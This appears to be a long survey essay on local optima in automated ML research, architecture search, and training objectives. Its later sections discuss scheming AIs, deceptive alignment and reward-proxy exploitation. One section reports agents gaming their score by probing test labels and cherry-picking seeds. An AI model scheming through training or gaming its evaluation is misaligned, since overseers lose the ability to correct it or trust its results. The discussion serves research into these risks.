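Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, recorded each step a keep-if-better agent took, which lets us see why its progress stopped. They gave the agent, which was based on a DeepSeek model, 30 trials and repeated the experiment three times. It behaved almost identically each time. It first tried a larger batch, which made the score worse. It then reduced weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and switched to short-range attention. Both changes helped a little. For the remaining 27 trials it mostly proposed those two changes again, at one point failing 22 times in a row.

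The file that the agent was stuck on was not a local optimum, because a single change would have made it much better. Cutting the batch from 524,288 tokens to a half or a quarter of that size improved the score by 0.039 to 0.065, several times the agent's total gain of about 0.009. Each training run lasted five minutes, so smaller batches allowed more training steps. Any search that tried changing each setting in both directions would have found the improvement. A search that raised or lowered one of a dozen settings at random in each trial would have had about a 72% chance of trying a smaller batch within 30 trials.

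The agent's knowledge had lowered p(x). Larger batches are often better in long training runs on powerful hardware, and the language model seems to have applied this rule where it did not hold. In the example from Ferreira and colleagues, CMA-ES, which contains no such rule, had already reduced the batch to 133,143 tokens, about a quarter of the starting size.

Qu and Lu tried two remedies. In one, the same language model reviewed the search every five trials and froze settings that had stopped helping. In the other, it read the search code and wrote new parts for it, such as a list of recent settings that the agent could not propose again.

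| Set-up | Improvement in each repeat (bits per byte) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.009, 0.008, 0.011 | 0.009 ± 0.002 |
| With freezing | 0.000, 0.010, 0.009 | 0.006 ± 0.006 |
| With freezing and new search code | 0.065, 0.011, 0.058 | 0.045 ± 0.030 |
| With new search code only | 0.001, 0.063, 0.039 | 0.034 ± 0.031 |

Freezing did not help because it locked the batch size after the failed increase, which also ruled out the decrease. The average with freezing and new search code was five times that of the plain loop. Qu and Lu credit the new code with forcing the agent to try other directions.

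The last row of the table weakens that explanation. In those three runs, the system failed to install the new code, yet two of them found the smaller batch anyway. If we count these runs as plain loops, the agent found the smaller batch in two of six runs without working new code and in two of three with it. If the four successes had fallen among the nine runs by chance, the three runs with working code would have included at least two of them 40% of the time. The experiment gives convincing evidence of why the plain loop stalled, but not of what fixed it.

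Small gains in such a loop can also be luck. The starting file's score varied between 1.094 and 1.114 across repeats, a wider range than the plain loop's total improvement. A loop that trains each candidate only once may keep a lucky change and then reject better ones that fail to beat the lucky score. The gains from the smaller batch are probably too large to be noise.

### When an agent's judgement gets worse

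Progress usually slows as a search goes on, partly because the easy improvements have already been made. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) found another reason using public logs from AutoSOTA, in which a language model tries to improve the code behind published machine learning papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of the changes helped, with an average gain of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% helped, with an average gain of 0.3%.

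The researchers then tested whether language models could tell in advance which changes would help. A model read descriptions of two proposed changes, without their results, and chose the more promising one. It judged each pair once in each order, and the researchers counted only consistent answers. Before the search had made any successful changes, 82.8% of these answers were right. After three or more successes, only 56.9% were right, which is not much better than guessing, even though the model answered consistently more often. One plausible reason is that early changes resemble those in published work, while later ones depend on a combination of modifications that nobody has written about.

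Much of this loss was avoidable. When the model also saw a few similar past attempts and whether each had worked, its accuracy late in the search rose to 83.5%, but it rose only to 70.8% when the model saw the complete history. Ji and Ding then built this memory into three working loops, which proposed several changes at a time and trained only the most promising one. With the same number of training runs, all three loops ended with better scores. Part of the late slowdown therefore came from the choice of experiments, and the designs could still be improved.

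A long run of failures can also end without intervention. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a loop that rewrote a research agent's code and kept a rewrite only if it improved the agent. In eight days, the loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. At step 27, after 21 failures in a row, the agent might have looked like a local optimum, but five more improvements followed. Its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of a similar agent that their company, Weco AI, had developed by hand over two years.

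Two other full runs of the same procedure accepted only two and four rewrites, so the search's path varied a good deal with chance. The final agent in the eight-day run matched or beat the company's agent on four outside benchmarks. But the version from step 47 beat the final agent on two of them, so the later changes that raised the grade did not help on every task.

### Do archives and islands help?

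An archive like AlphaEvolve's keeps some of the designs that a loop accepting only improvements would discard. Wang and colleagues enlarged the archive in their version of AlphaEvolve to 10,000 programs, from 70 in the OpenEvolve settings they started with. They report that larger archives gave better final results as they used more computing power.

They also trained the language model by reinforcement learning while it worked on a problem. This adds an incentive to copy existing programs, because if the reward is the new program's score, copying a good parent earns a high reward with no risk. The system gives a penalty of 0.3 for an unchanged program and also penalises copies of any other program in the store. Models trained this way did better than the same models without the training on all four problems tested, and some of the gain carried over to other problems.

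Near-duplicates are a milder form of the same problem. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out that separate requests to a language model often return nearly the same rewrite, because no request includes the answers to the others. They ask for several different programs in a single reply, starting with five. If three rounds in a row add nothing to an island's archive, the system asks for two more programs per reply, up to seven. If all three rounds add something, it asks for two fewer, which saves money. Across eight tasks in mathematics and chip programming, Yang and colleagues report better and more consistent results than other systems at the same cost.

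Islands do not always help. Kravatskiy and colleagues found no benefit from them in preliminary trials and used a single population. Their programs already made large jumps on their own, which may explain why islands did not help.

The language model's first drafts, rather than the search that follows, may account for some of these systems' success. Kravatskiy and colleagues asked a strong model for five starting programs with the same prompt and found them varied and competitive before any evolution. They note that this fits a 2025 study by Gideoni and colleagues. To find out what evolution adds, a developer would have to compare the evolved programs with an equal number of independent drafts. If the drafts do as well, restarts were more useful for that problem than a long series of incremental improvements.

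### Nine research agents at Anthropic

Editing a training file is a narrow task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem, which was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The agents ran their own experiments and shared findings and code. The score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

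(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels were right 80% of the time, a student that was right 70% of the time would score 0.5.

When the agents chose their own approaches, they soon converged on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers measured this by sorting ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy of the agents' choices. Giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction at the start kept the entropy up, and the team improved faster and ended with a higher score. Assigning specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance worked much worse in early tests. Those ideas also clustered, and many that sounded good failed in practice.

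With assigned directions, the agents reached a score of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work over five days, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best result was a much lower 0.23. The comparison is uneven because the two efforts differed in size and only the agents could invent new methods. A few sentences of human guidance about where to start improved the agents' results.

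Wen and colleagues also argue that agents have an advantage over evolutionary search because they can find out why an idea failed. Suppose a good method scores badly because its gradients became too large. An evolutionary search uses only the score and may drop the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the training log, lower the learning rate and try again. This is the strongest reason to expect agents to escape local optima that trap evolutionary search. The researchers call this advantage a preliminary lesson from development, and they did not test it at full scale.

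The search was effective enough that the agents also found flaws in its objective. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score each time. Some trained many models with different seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct labels for the test questions they were least sure about. The researchers had not predicted either trick. They also tested two of the agents' methods on new sets of mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics.

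The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system to test one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the original problem. The method improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. It relies on the strong model's preferences between two answers, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences badly, because they had tried only one simple way of asking for them.

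## How architectures are chosen, by automated search and by researchers

Autoresearch agents mostly adjust a design that somebody else chose. The largest part of that design is the architecture, meaning the operations a network performs and how they connect. Researchers have tried to automate the choice of architecture since the 1990s, and a 2016 paper by Zoph and Le set off a boom in this work, now called neural architecture search.

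### Why architecture search disappointed

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides an automated search system into three parts. The first is the search space, the set of designs the system may consider. Designing a whole network involves too many choices, so most systems design a small block, called a cell, and repeat it to build the network. In the NAS-Bench-201 benchmark, a cell has six connections, each with one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible designs.

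The second part is the search method, which picks the designs to try. It can be random sampling, a genetic algorithm, reinforcement learning or a form of gradient descent. The third part estimates how good each design is. The earliest systems trained every candidate in full, which took thousands of days of graphics processor (GPU) time. Later systems stopped training early, or used one shared set of weights for all the designs. Sharing weights reduced the computation for a whole search to about that of training one network, but made the estimates less accurate.

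Li and Talwalkar compared elaborate search methods with random search. Random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while the published figure for ENAS, a leading method based on reinforcement learning, was 2.89%. DARTS, which used gradient descent, did better than this baseline. But when random search used shared weights, it roughly matched DARTS on images and set a record on a language task. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent conference papers on new search methods and could not exactly reproduce any of them from the published material.

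In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) tried hill climbing, training every neighbour of the current design at each step. In NAS-Bench-201 a design has 24 neighbours, because each of its six connections can switch to four other operations. If the scores were independent random numbers, one design in 25 would be a local optimum, or 625 in all. White and colleagues found 616 with random scores and far fewer with real ones.

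| Score for each design | Local optima | Starts that reach the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three training runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| One of the three runs, picked at random | 55 | 6.71% |
| Random number | 616 | 0.717% |

More than half of the local optima in the second row are due to noise, as those designs scored well by chance in their one training run. Five random starts would all miss the best design 71% of the time with single-run scores, compared with 4% with averaged scores. On two larger benchmarks, hill climbing with low-noise scores beat every other method that White and colleagues tested, including an evolutionary one.

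If random search and hill climbing do about as well as elaborate methods, local optima probably did not limit the results much. The search spaces are more likely to have limited them. For its language task, DARTS built a recurrent cell, which processes text one word at a time, by joining eight points with four simple functions. No arrangement of those parts lets the network directly access any earlier word, which is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Even a perfect search of the DARTS space would therefore have missed the transformer, which had been public since 2017.

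### Language models as architects

Language models can search a much wider space, because they write architectures as code. Much of this work concerns alternatives to the transformer's attention operation. Attention compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention and state-space models instead pass a fixed-size memory from token to token, as older recurrent networks did. The computation they need grows only in proportion to the text's length, but the memory can lose details.

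Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, let a language model design linear-attention networks in 1,773 experiments. They trained the candidates at 20 million weights, retested about 150 at 340 million, and declared 105 of those state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. Averaged over 14 tests, the best of the five beat the human-designed DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points. Mamba2, also human-designed, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also claims a gain nearly three times Mamba2's.

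The published scores give some support to readers who suspected that the winning designs won by luck. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet in the same comparison. A single test of yes-or-no questions accounts for 0.47 of those points, so one erratic test can move the average by almost half of the winner's lead. The five finalists' average gain also fell from 0.77 points on the tests that guided the search to 0.29 on new ones. The search found designs that work at larger sizes, but the evidence that they are much better than human designs is weak. About half of the ideas in them came from human papers, according to a language model's classification of their components.

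Liu, An and colleagues (2026) got a stronger result in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave each of 16 agents based on GPT-6 Astra the background of a different scientific field, and allowed the team 80 proposals. Every candidate had the same training compute and could take at most 20% more time per step than the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. The best design adds a second, simpler memory to the baseline's. At 1.3 billion weights, it beat the baseline in all five kinds of test, although its lead in one kind of retrieval test shrank from 4 points in the small models to 0.4.

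This design came from revising a worse one. One agent changed the order in which the two memories learn from an error, which improved word prediction but hurt reasoning and retrieval. Another agent studied that result and reversed the order, which produced the winning design. A loop that keeps only improvements would have discarded the worse design and might also have lost the record of what went wrong.

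Liu and colleagues also ran the team without the scientific backgrounds. That run stopped improving after proposal 22 of 80. On a scale where the baseline scores 0, it ended at 0.54, while the full team reached 1.04. Liu and colleagues say the backgrounds helped the team escape local minima. The full team's result shows that a better design existed within the same rules. But each version ran only once, so the team without backgrounds may have had bad luck. Both teams also had to keep the network's depth, width and other layers fixed, so neither could have found a completely different kind of network.

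### The hardware lottery

Researchers also search over architectures. They change a published design, train the new version and publish the result if it beats the standard designs, and other people build on the paper. Thousands of people do this in parallel, but they mostly use the same chips, software and benchmarks, so they tend to favor the same designs. This weakens the protection against premature convergence that parallel search ought to provide.

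*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than rival ideas. Good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures for years. Hooker warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to work on anything unusual. A design that wins this way may be the best choice for anyone who has to use today's chips. But when chipmakers then optimise the next chips for that design, its lead grows for reasons unrelated to its merits.

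Some effects of hardware are measurable. *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) finds that state-space models use a chip's computing units inefficiently. They run faster than transformers only on long texts, where attention is slow because it has to move so much data.

Software adds a similar obstacle. Xu and colleagues stopped any run that trained more than twice as slowly as the baseline. Such limits are sensible, but a new operation is often slow until somebody writes optimised code for it, and few people will write it for a design with no results.

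Training recipes also favour established designs, because researchers have spent years tuning the recipes for them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers long believed plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. A new design can likewise perform worse than an established one because its training settings have not been tuned.

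The choice of benchmark also affects which designs are selected. Liu and colleagues found a design that was much better on one prediction test but worse at retrieval and reasoning when they rewarded their agents only for word prediction. Researchers who judge designs mainly by prediction may pass over one that is better at other tasks.

The last obstacle is that a new design can be less efficient than the old one in small tests but more efficient at large scale. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁷ operations, roughly the size of the first-stage runs by Xu and colleagues, but its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. The two designs are equally efficient at 10¹⁹ operations, and at 10²⁵ the new one needs an eighth as much compute as the old one. The new design would fail a small test, and a large test is too expensive to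 run on a design that has already failed a small one.

### How the field changed course before

Neural networks were themselves once neglected, partly because of the exaggerated fear of bad local minima that Kawaguchi describes. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, although its basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. The old design performed better because GPUs, which companies had built for video games, could by then do a network's matrix multiplications quickly, and because the contest supplied more than a million labelled images. A small group of researchers had kept working on networks in the meantime, which preserved the idea until the hardware was available, much as an archive keeps a weak candidate that later proves useful.

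The move from recurrent networks to transformers, by contrast, did not require a worse design first. Before 2017 the standard network for language was a recurrent design called long short-term memory (LSTM). Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which many variations of the LSTM brought little benefit, as we would expect near a local optimum for small changes. But in 2014 researchers improved recurrent translation networks by adding attention, and in 2017 the inventors of the transformer kept the attention and removed the recurrence. The transformer also suited GPUs much better, because it can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to take them in order.

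Gundlach and colleagues compared small LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The trend implies a ratio of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it was already large in small models. If it had appeared only at large scale, researchers might have taken much longer to notice it.

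### Where the gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to attribute that gain to particular changes and could account for a factor of about 3,360.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
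| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second row is an example of lock-in by a recipe. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow as fast as model size. The two rules perform similarly at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested but differently at larger ones, so small experiments could not reveal the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many developers followed either rule.

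Most individual changes to the transformer, such as new activation functions, gave less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. In small models, the separate gains over the LSTM multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. These results support premise 3 at the level of design, since years of small changes achieved much less than one large change. However, the factor of 352 is extrapolated from tiny models to runs with hundreds of thousands of times as much compute, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

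Architecture may not be the main source of more recent progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tested, 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. All the recipes used transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from the LSTM. Patel and Han also think better recipes were mainly valuable for making very large runs possible, which small experiments cannot measure.

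In their results, a simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. The two effects interacted little, which suggests that researchers can improve the data and the recipe separately without getting stuck in a local optimum, at least at this scale.

### Rivals to the transformer

Several teams have compared transformers with newer designs at equal compute. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget, over a 30,000-fold range. Its memory takes less compute to run than attention, so the same budget is enough to train a larger model.

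But Beck and colleagues include the xLSTM's own developers, and they trained both designs with a recipe derived from the xLSTM's. Their transformer followed the 2023 model Llama 2. A lower average loss can also hide a specific weakness. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) reports that models with only linear attention still trail transformers at retrieving details from a text, while a hybrid that keeps some of the transformer's attention layers nearly matches them.

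The best large comparison also concerns a hybrid. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights. They replaced the three quarters of its layers that used attention only over nearby text with recurrent layers, and kept the layers with full attention. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. It initially scored lower on programming, at 17.1% against 19.6%, but slightly higher after a further stage of training.

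The two models differed in a few other settings, and one run of each gives little indication of how much of the difference in results was due to chance. Still, Merrill and colleagues matched the two designs' training speed and kept most of a recipe that others had developed for the transformer, which should have favoured the transformer. The hybrid also did better in their smaller, fully controlled experiments.

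If replacing some layers counts as a single move, the pure transformer therefore does not appear to be a local optimum. Developers can convert a finished transformer into a hybrid by swapping some layers and training it further. Several, including the teams behind Qwen and Kimi, have already released hybrids. Merrill and colleagues say the field has not yet agreed whether the benefits justify the cost and risk of switching. The search for better architectures seems more slow than trapped at a local optimum.

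A much better design could still exist further away. To show that the field had missed one, researchers, preferably with no stake in the outcome, would have to train it and a current transformer on the same data, with equal compute and tuning effort. The new design would have to outperform the transformer at several scales, including a large one, and on retrieval and programming as well as average loss. A 1.5-fold gain would not be enough, because a better learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast in one of the comparisons by Wen and colleagues. A fivefold or tenfold gain that held up as the models grew would be convincing.

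Researchers could then look for the reason. If the new design outperformed the transformer at equal numbers of operations but did worse at equal training time on current chips, the hardware lottery would be a likely explanation. If it also did better at equal training time, and people could have trained it years earlier, hardware would be a weak explanation. Researchers could also test intermediate designs between the transformer and the new one. If each of those was worse than the transformer, the field had been at a local optimum for changes of that size. If each was a little better than the last, researchers could have reached the new design in small steps but had not taken them.

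## What a local optimum would mean for a system's goals and inner workings

A score measures how well a system does a task, not how the system works inside or what it would do in situations nobody scored. Some concerns about local optima are about these unmeasured features. A search by small steps might build something like pain into an AI system, as evolution did in animals. Training might also leave a system with accidental goals that would have been different in another run. The opposite concern is that the search might succeed too well, because the best solution to a badly chosen objective can be worse than a mediocre one.

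### Pain as a product of search

Pain steers animals away from injury. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, suggest that it might be the simplest way to do so, since evolution found it. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might then build worker robots or software agents that feel pain, if that were the most efficient way to control their behavior. *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* adds that sentience, the capacity to feel, may have evolved more than once, which suggests that it is a useful kind of algorithm. The dialogue includes the objection that sentience was useful to competing organisms, whereas the components of an AI system need not compete.

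Evolution produced pain, but this is weak evidence that pain is the simplest solution, because it could be a local optimum, like the route of the recurrent laryngeal nerve. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves without noticing, so removing pain and changing nothing else makes a person worse at avoiding harm. We would expect this whether pain is only a local optimum or the best possible design.

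If pain is only a local optimum, a designer who can make large changes could do without it. Another search that takes small steps, as evolution does, might still arrive at pain, but only if it also had a similar problem to solve, similar parts to build with and similar limits on the result.

A language model in pretraining faces a very different problem from an animal's, because it has no body to protect. It also learns differently. Pain signals to an animal's brain that something has gone wrong, and the brain learns from it. A network can learn without containing any such signal, because a separate program trains it. If we follow Byrnes and compare the genome to the programmers' code, pain corresponds to the reward that engineers write, so training doesn't have to discover it. A network might still develop an internal warning signal if it had to learn from its mistakes during a long task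 while its weights stayed fixed.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes how evolution and gradient descent work under different limits. A genome is small, so evolution favours designs with a short description. Gradient descent has weights to spare and favours the best result from a fixed amount of computation, so it may produce a loose collection of rules of thumb. If so, a compact all-purpose signal like pain would have less of an advantage in a network than in an animal. One commenter replied that the post overstates how much genome size matters.

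If pain evolved several times, each origin is like a restart of a search that ends on the same peak. Animals that inherited pain from a common ancestor don't count as separate restarts. Repeated origins would suggest that natural selection acting on nervous systems can reach that peak from many starting points, but they would be weak evidence about other kinds of search.

*Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses whether artificial minds could run on "gradients of bliss", where a bad outcome feels less good instead of painful, but reaches no firm conclusion. Reinforcement learning doesn't always need negative rewards. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same updates as rewards of 0 and 1. The sign does matter in other cases, such as an agent that loses a point at every step until it finds the exit. It will learn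 to hurry, but changing the loss to a gain would teach it to stay.

A system with only positive rewards might still suffer. If suffering depends on what a signal does inside the system, adding 10 to every reward makes no difference. Nobody knows which features of a network would amount to suffering, or whether today's networks have any of them. Behaviour is poor evidence in language models, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create them in large numbers. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, it may be much rarer.

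One of their cases doesn't depend on local optima. Suppose a superintelligence wants to fill the universe with happy lives and believes that every second of delay prevents 10¹⁴ of them. It might build its colonising robots from components that suffer, because developing an alternative would take longer. It could find a better design but would stop searching early, much as a developer ends a training run when further gains are not worth the cost.

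### Where accidental goals could come from

Here, a system has a goal if it tends to bring about the same result even when circumstances change. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training will leave AI systems with many shallow, badly aimed drives. Its main example is the squirrel, which hoards nuts by instinct. Planning for the winter in order to have offspring would take a much more sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive before they could evolve one. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sugar because it once led them to nutritious food. The supplement predicts that gradient descent will use whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time, and suggests that language models acquired a drive to flatter users in this way.

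The flattery has at least two possible explanations. It may be a habit that training reached early and never replaced. Or people may have rated flattering answers higher, so that the objective rewards flattery. The second explanation is also consistent with the supplement, according to which the training data fit "do what is helpful" and "do what people call helpful" equally well. If flattery is a leftover habit, longer training or different random seeds should sometimes remove it. If the objective rewards it, nearly every run should produce it, and a better search would make it more convincing.

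Rules of thumb could also be the best design available. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* describes a network as a computation with perhaps 50 steps in sequence. Comparing many possible plans uses steps and memory that the network could use for better rules of thumb. The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where planning may be worth the extra steps and memory. On this account, a network with shallow drives is not at a poor local optimum, because a planner of the same size would score worse.

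#### The nearest goal that earns full reward

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines goals that extend beyond the episode, the limited stretch of activity that training scores. Suppose a system earns reward for collecting gold coins. "Collect coins in this episode" and "collect as many coins as possible over all time" can earn the same reward if the system has few chances to trade coins now for more later. Once the system understands that it is in training, the second goal gives it a reason to cooperate, because cooperating helps it avoid modification and pursue coins freely afterwards. Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer.

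Suppose a system's possible goals are numbered from 0 to 10. Goals 3 to 7 all earn full reward, and the others earn less the further they are from that range. The designers want goal 5. A local search that accepts only improvements stops at 3 if it starts at 0, and at 7 if it starts at 10. Both searches succeed by the objective, because no goal scores higher, but they stop at opposite edges of a plateau of equal reward, and neither reaches goal 5.

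If training stops at the nearest goal that earns full reward, a system's starting point determines which goal it ends up with. Some people expect goals to "crystallise" once they earn full reward, because changing them no longer earns more, while the system's knowledge and skills continue to improve. Carlsmith thinks goals might instead keep changing, and that training might be loose enough for a system to keep a goal that earns slightly less. Small pressures unrelated to reward, such as a preference for simpler networks, could also move every training run towards similar full-reward goals, wherever it started.

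Designers can shrink the plateau by adding tests on which the goals lead to different scores. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin around during training separates the two goals, because going right no longer always reaches the coin. This is more promising before a system understands that it is in training, because after that a schemer would pass every test it recognised.

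### High and low path dependence

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described two extremes. With high path dependence, training runs of the same kind can produce very different models, depending on what each model learned first. With low path dependence, they all produce essentially the same simple solution. He considered both possible and leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

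As evidence for high path dependence, he cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT (trained it further on a narrower task) many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models behaved very differently on new kinds of examples. He also cites reinforcement learning, where an agent can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in another with an identical set-up.

His evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a small network trained on arithmetic gets new problems wrong for a long time and then settles on an exact method. He also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that happen to fit the data. The two methods tended to find similar solutions with similar probabilities. If that holds in general, the chance that training produces a given behaviour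 depends mostly on how many settings of the weights produce it, and little on the route that training takes.

Researchers call a task underspecified if several solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Different training runs on such a task can still give the same result. Hubinger's example is a network trained to sort red shapes of one kind from blue shapes of another. It could use colour or shape, and only a test with the colours swapped would reveal which. According to Hubinger, networks always learn to use colour. If the designer wanted the network to use shape, repeating the training with other seeds would not reveal the mistake, because every run would produce a network that sorts by colour.

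#### What equal scores can hide

Equal scores are weak evidence of equal behaviour in rare situations. If a situation makes up one test case in 10,000, two models that do opposite things in it will differ in score by at most 0.01 percentage points as a result. The models that van der Wal and colleagues trained scored alike and often disagreed on individual questions, but they may not differ in their goals, because two models that guess on hard questions will often disagree. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger models from different pretraining runs become more alike again late in training, so these runs are less likely to differ greatly, at least on ordinary text.

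But similar knowledge doesn't guarantee similar goals. Hubinger's argument assumes that capable models will all fully understand what their designers want, but may comply for different reasons. One model may share the designers' values, another may work out what the designers want and do it, and a third may do the same only to get through training. Because all three would need an accurate picture of the designers' wishes, researchers who compared the models' representations (the patterns of internal activity that stand for things in the world) might find close matches despite the different goals.

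*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a model's history can matter. It studied models trained on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the trainers wanted. Before the models regularly exploited the proxy, they became better at judging whether their own answers were correct, then became better at predicting what the proxy would reward, and then began to reason about how to exploit the difference. Switching to the correct reward stopped the open exploitation, but the researchers could still bring out the underlying ability. The exploitation quickly resumed when the proxy returned.

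A model with this history and a model that had never seen the proxy could therefore behave equally well under the correct reward and still differ internally. This is path dependence in something close to a goal, though a learned skill at exploiting scores is narrower than the lasting ambitions in Carlsmith's examples. These findings don't establish how often separate training runs of a frontier model would end with different goals.

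### When a better search gives a worse result

A search that finds the global optimum of the wrong objective can do more harm than one that gets stuck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the objective. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised answers for the proxy's score, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

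The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the choice of answers from the original model's using the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the chosen answers. Here π is the new probability of an answer and π₀ its original probability. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed

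R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made up for illustration.

| Answers drawn (n) | Distance (d) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
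| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Someone who saw only the proxy's scores would prefer the last row, since drawing more answers can only raise the best proxy score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d). The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem.

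Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain why the gold reward falls. If the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A fall requires something more, such as unusual answers for which the proxy's errors are especially large.

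Larger proxies and more training data gave better results in these experiments. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from that point, so it worked like stopping early. Developers can get the same benefit by checking progress against fresh human judgements and stopping when those get worse. A local optimum would be a much less dependable way to stop the search, because nothing ensures that the search gets stuck near the point where the gold reward is highest.

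#### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far developers should optimise for a given amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the possible gain grows roughly as

σ√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Whichever of the two terms is smaller holds back the result. Optimising beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

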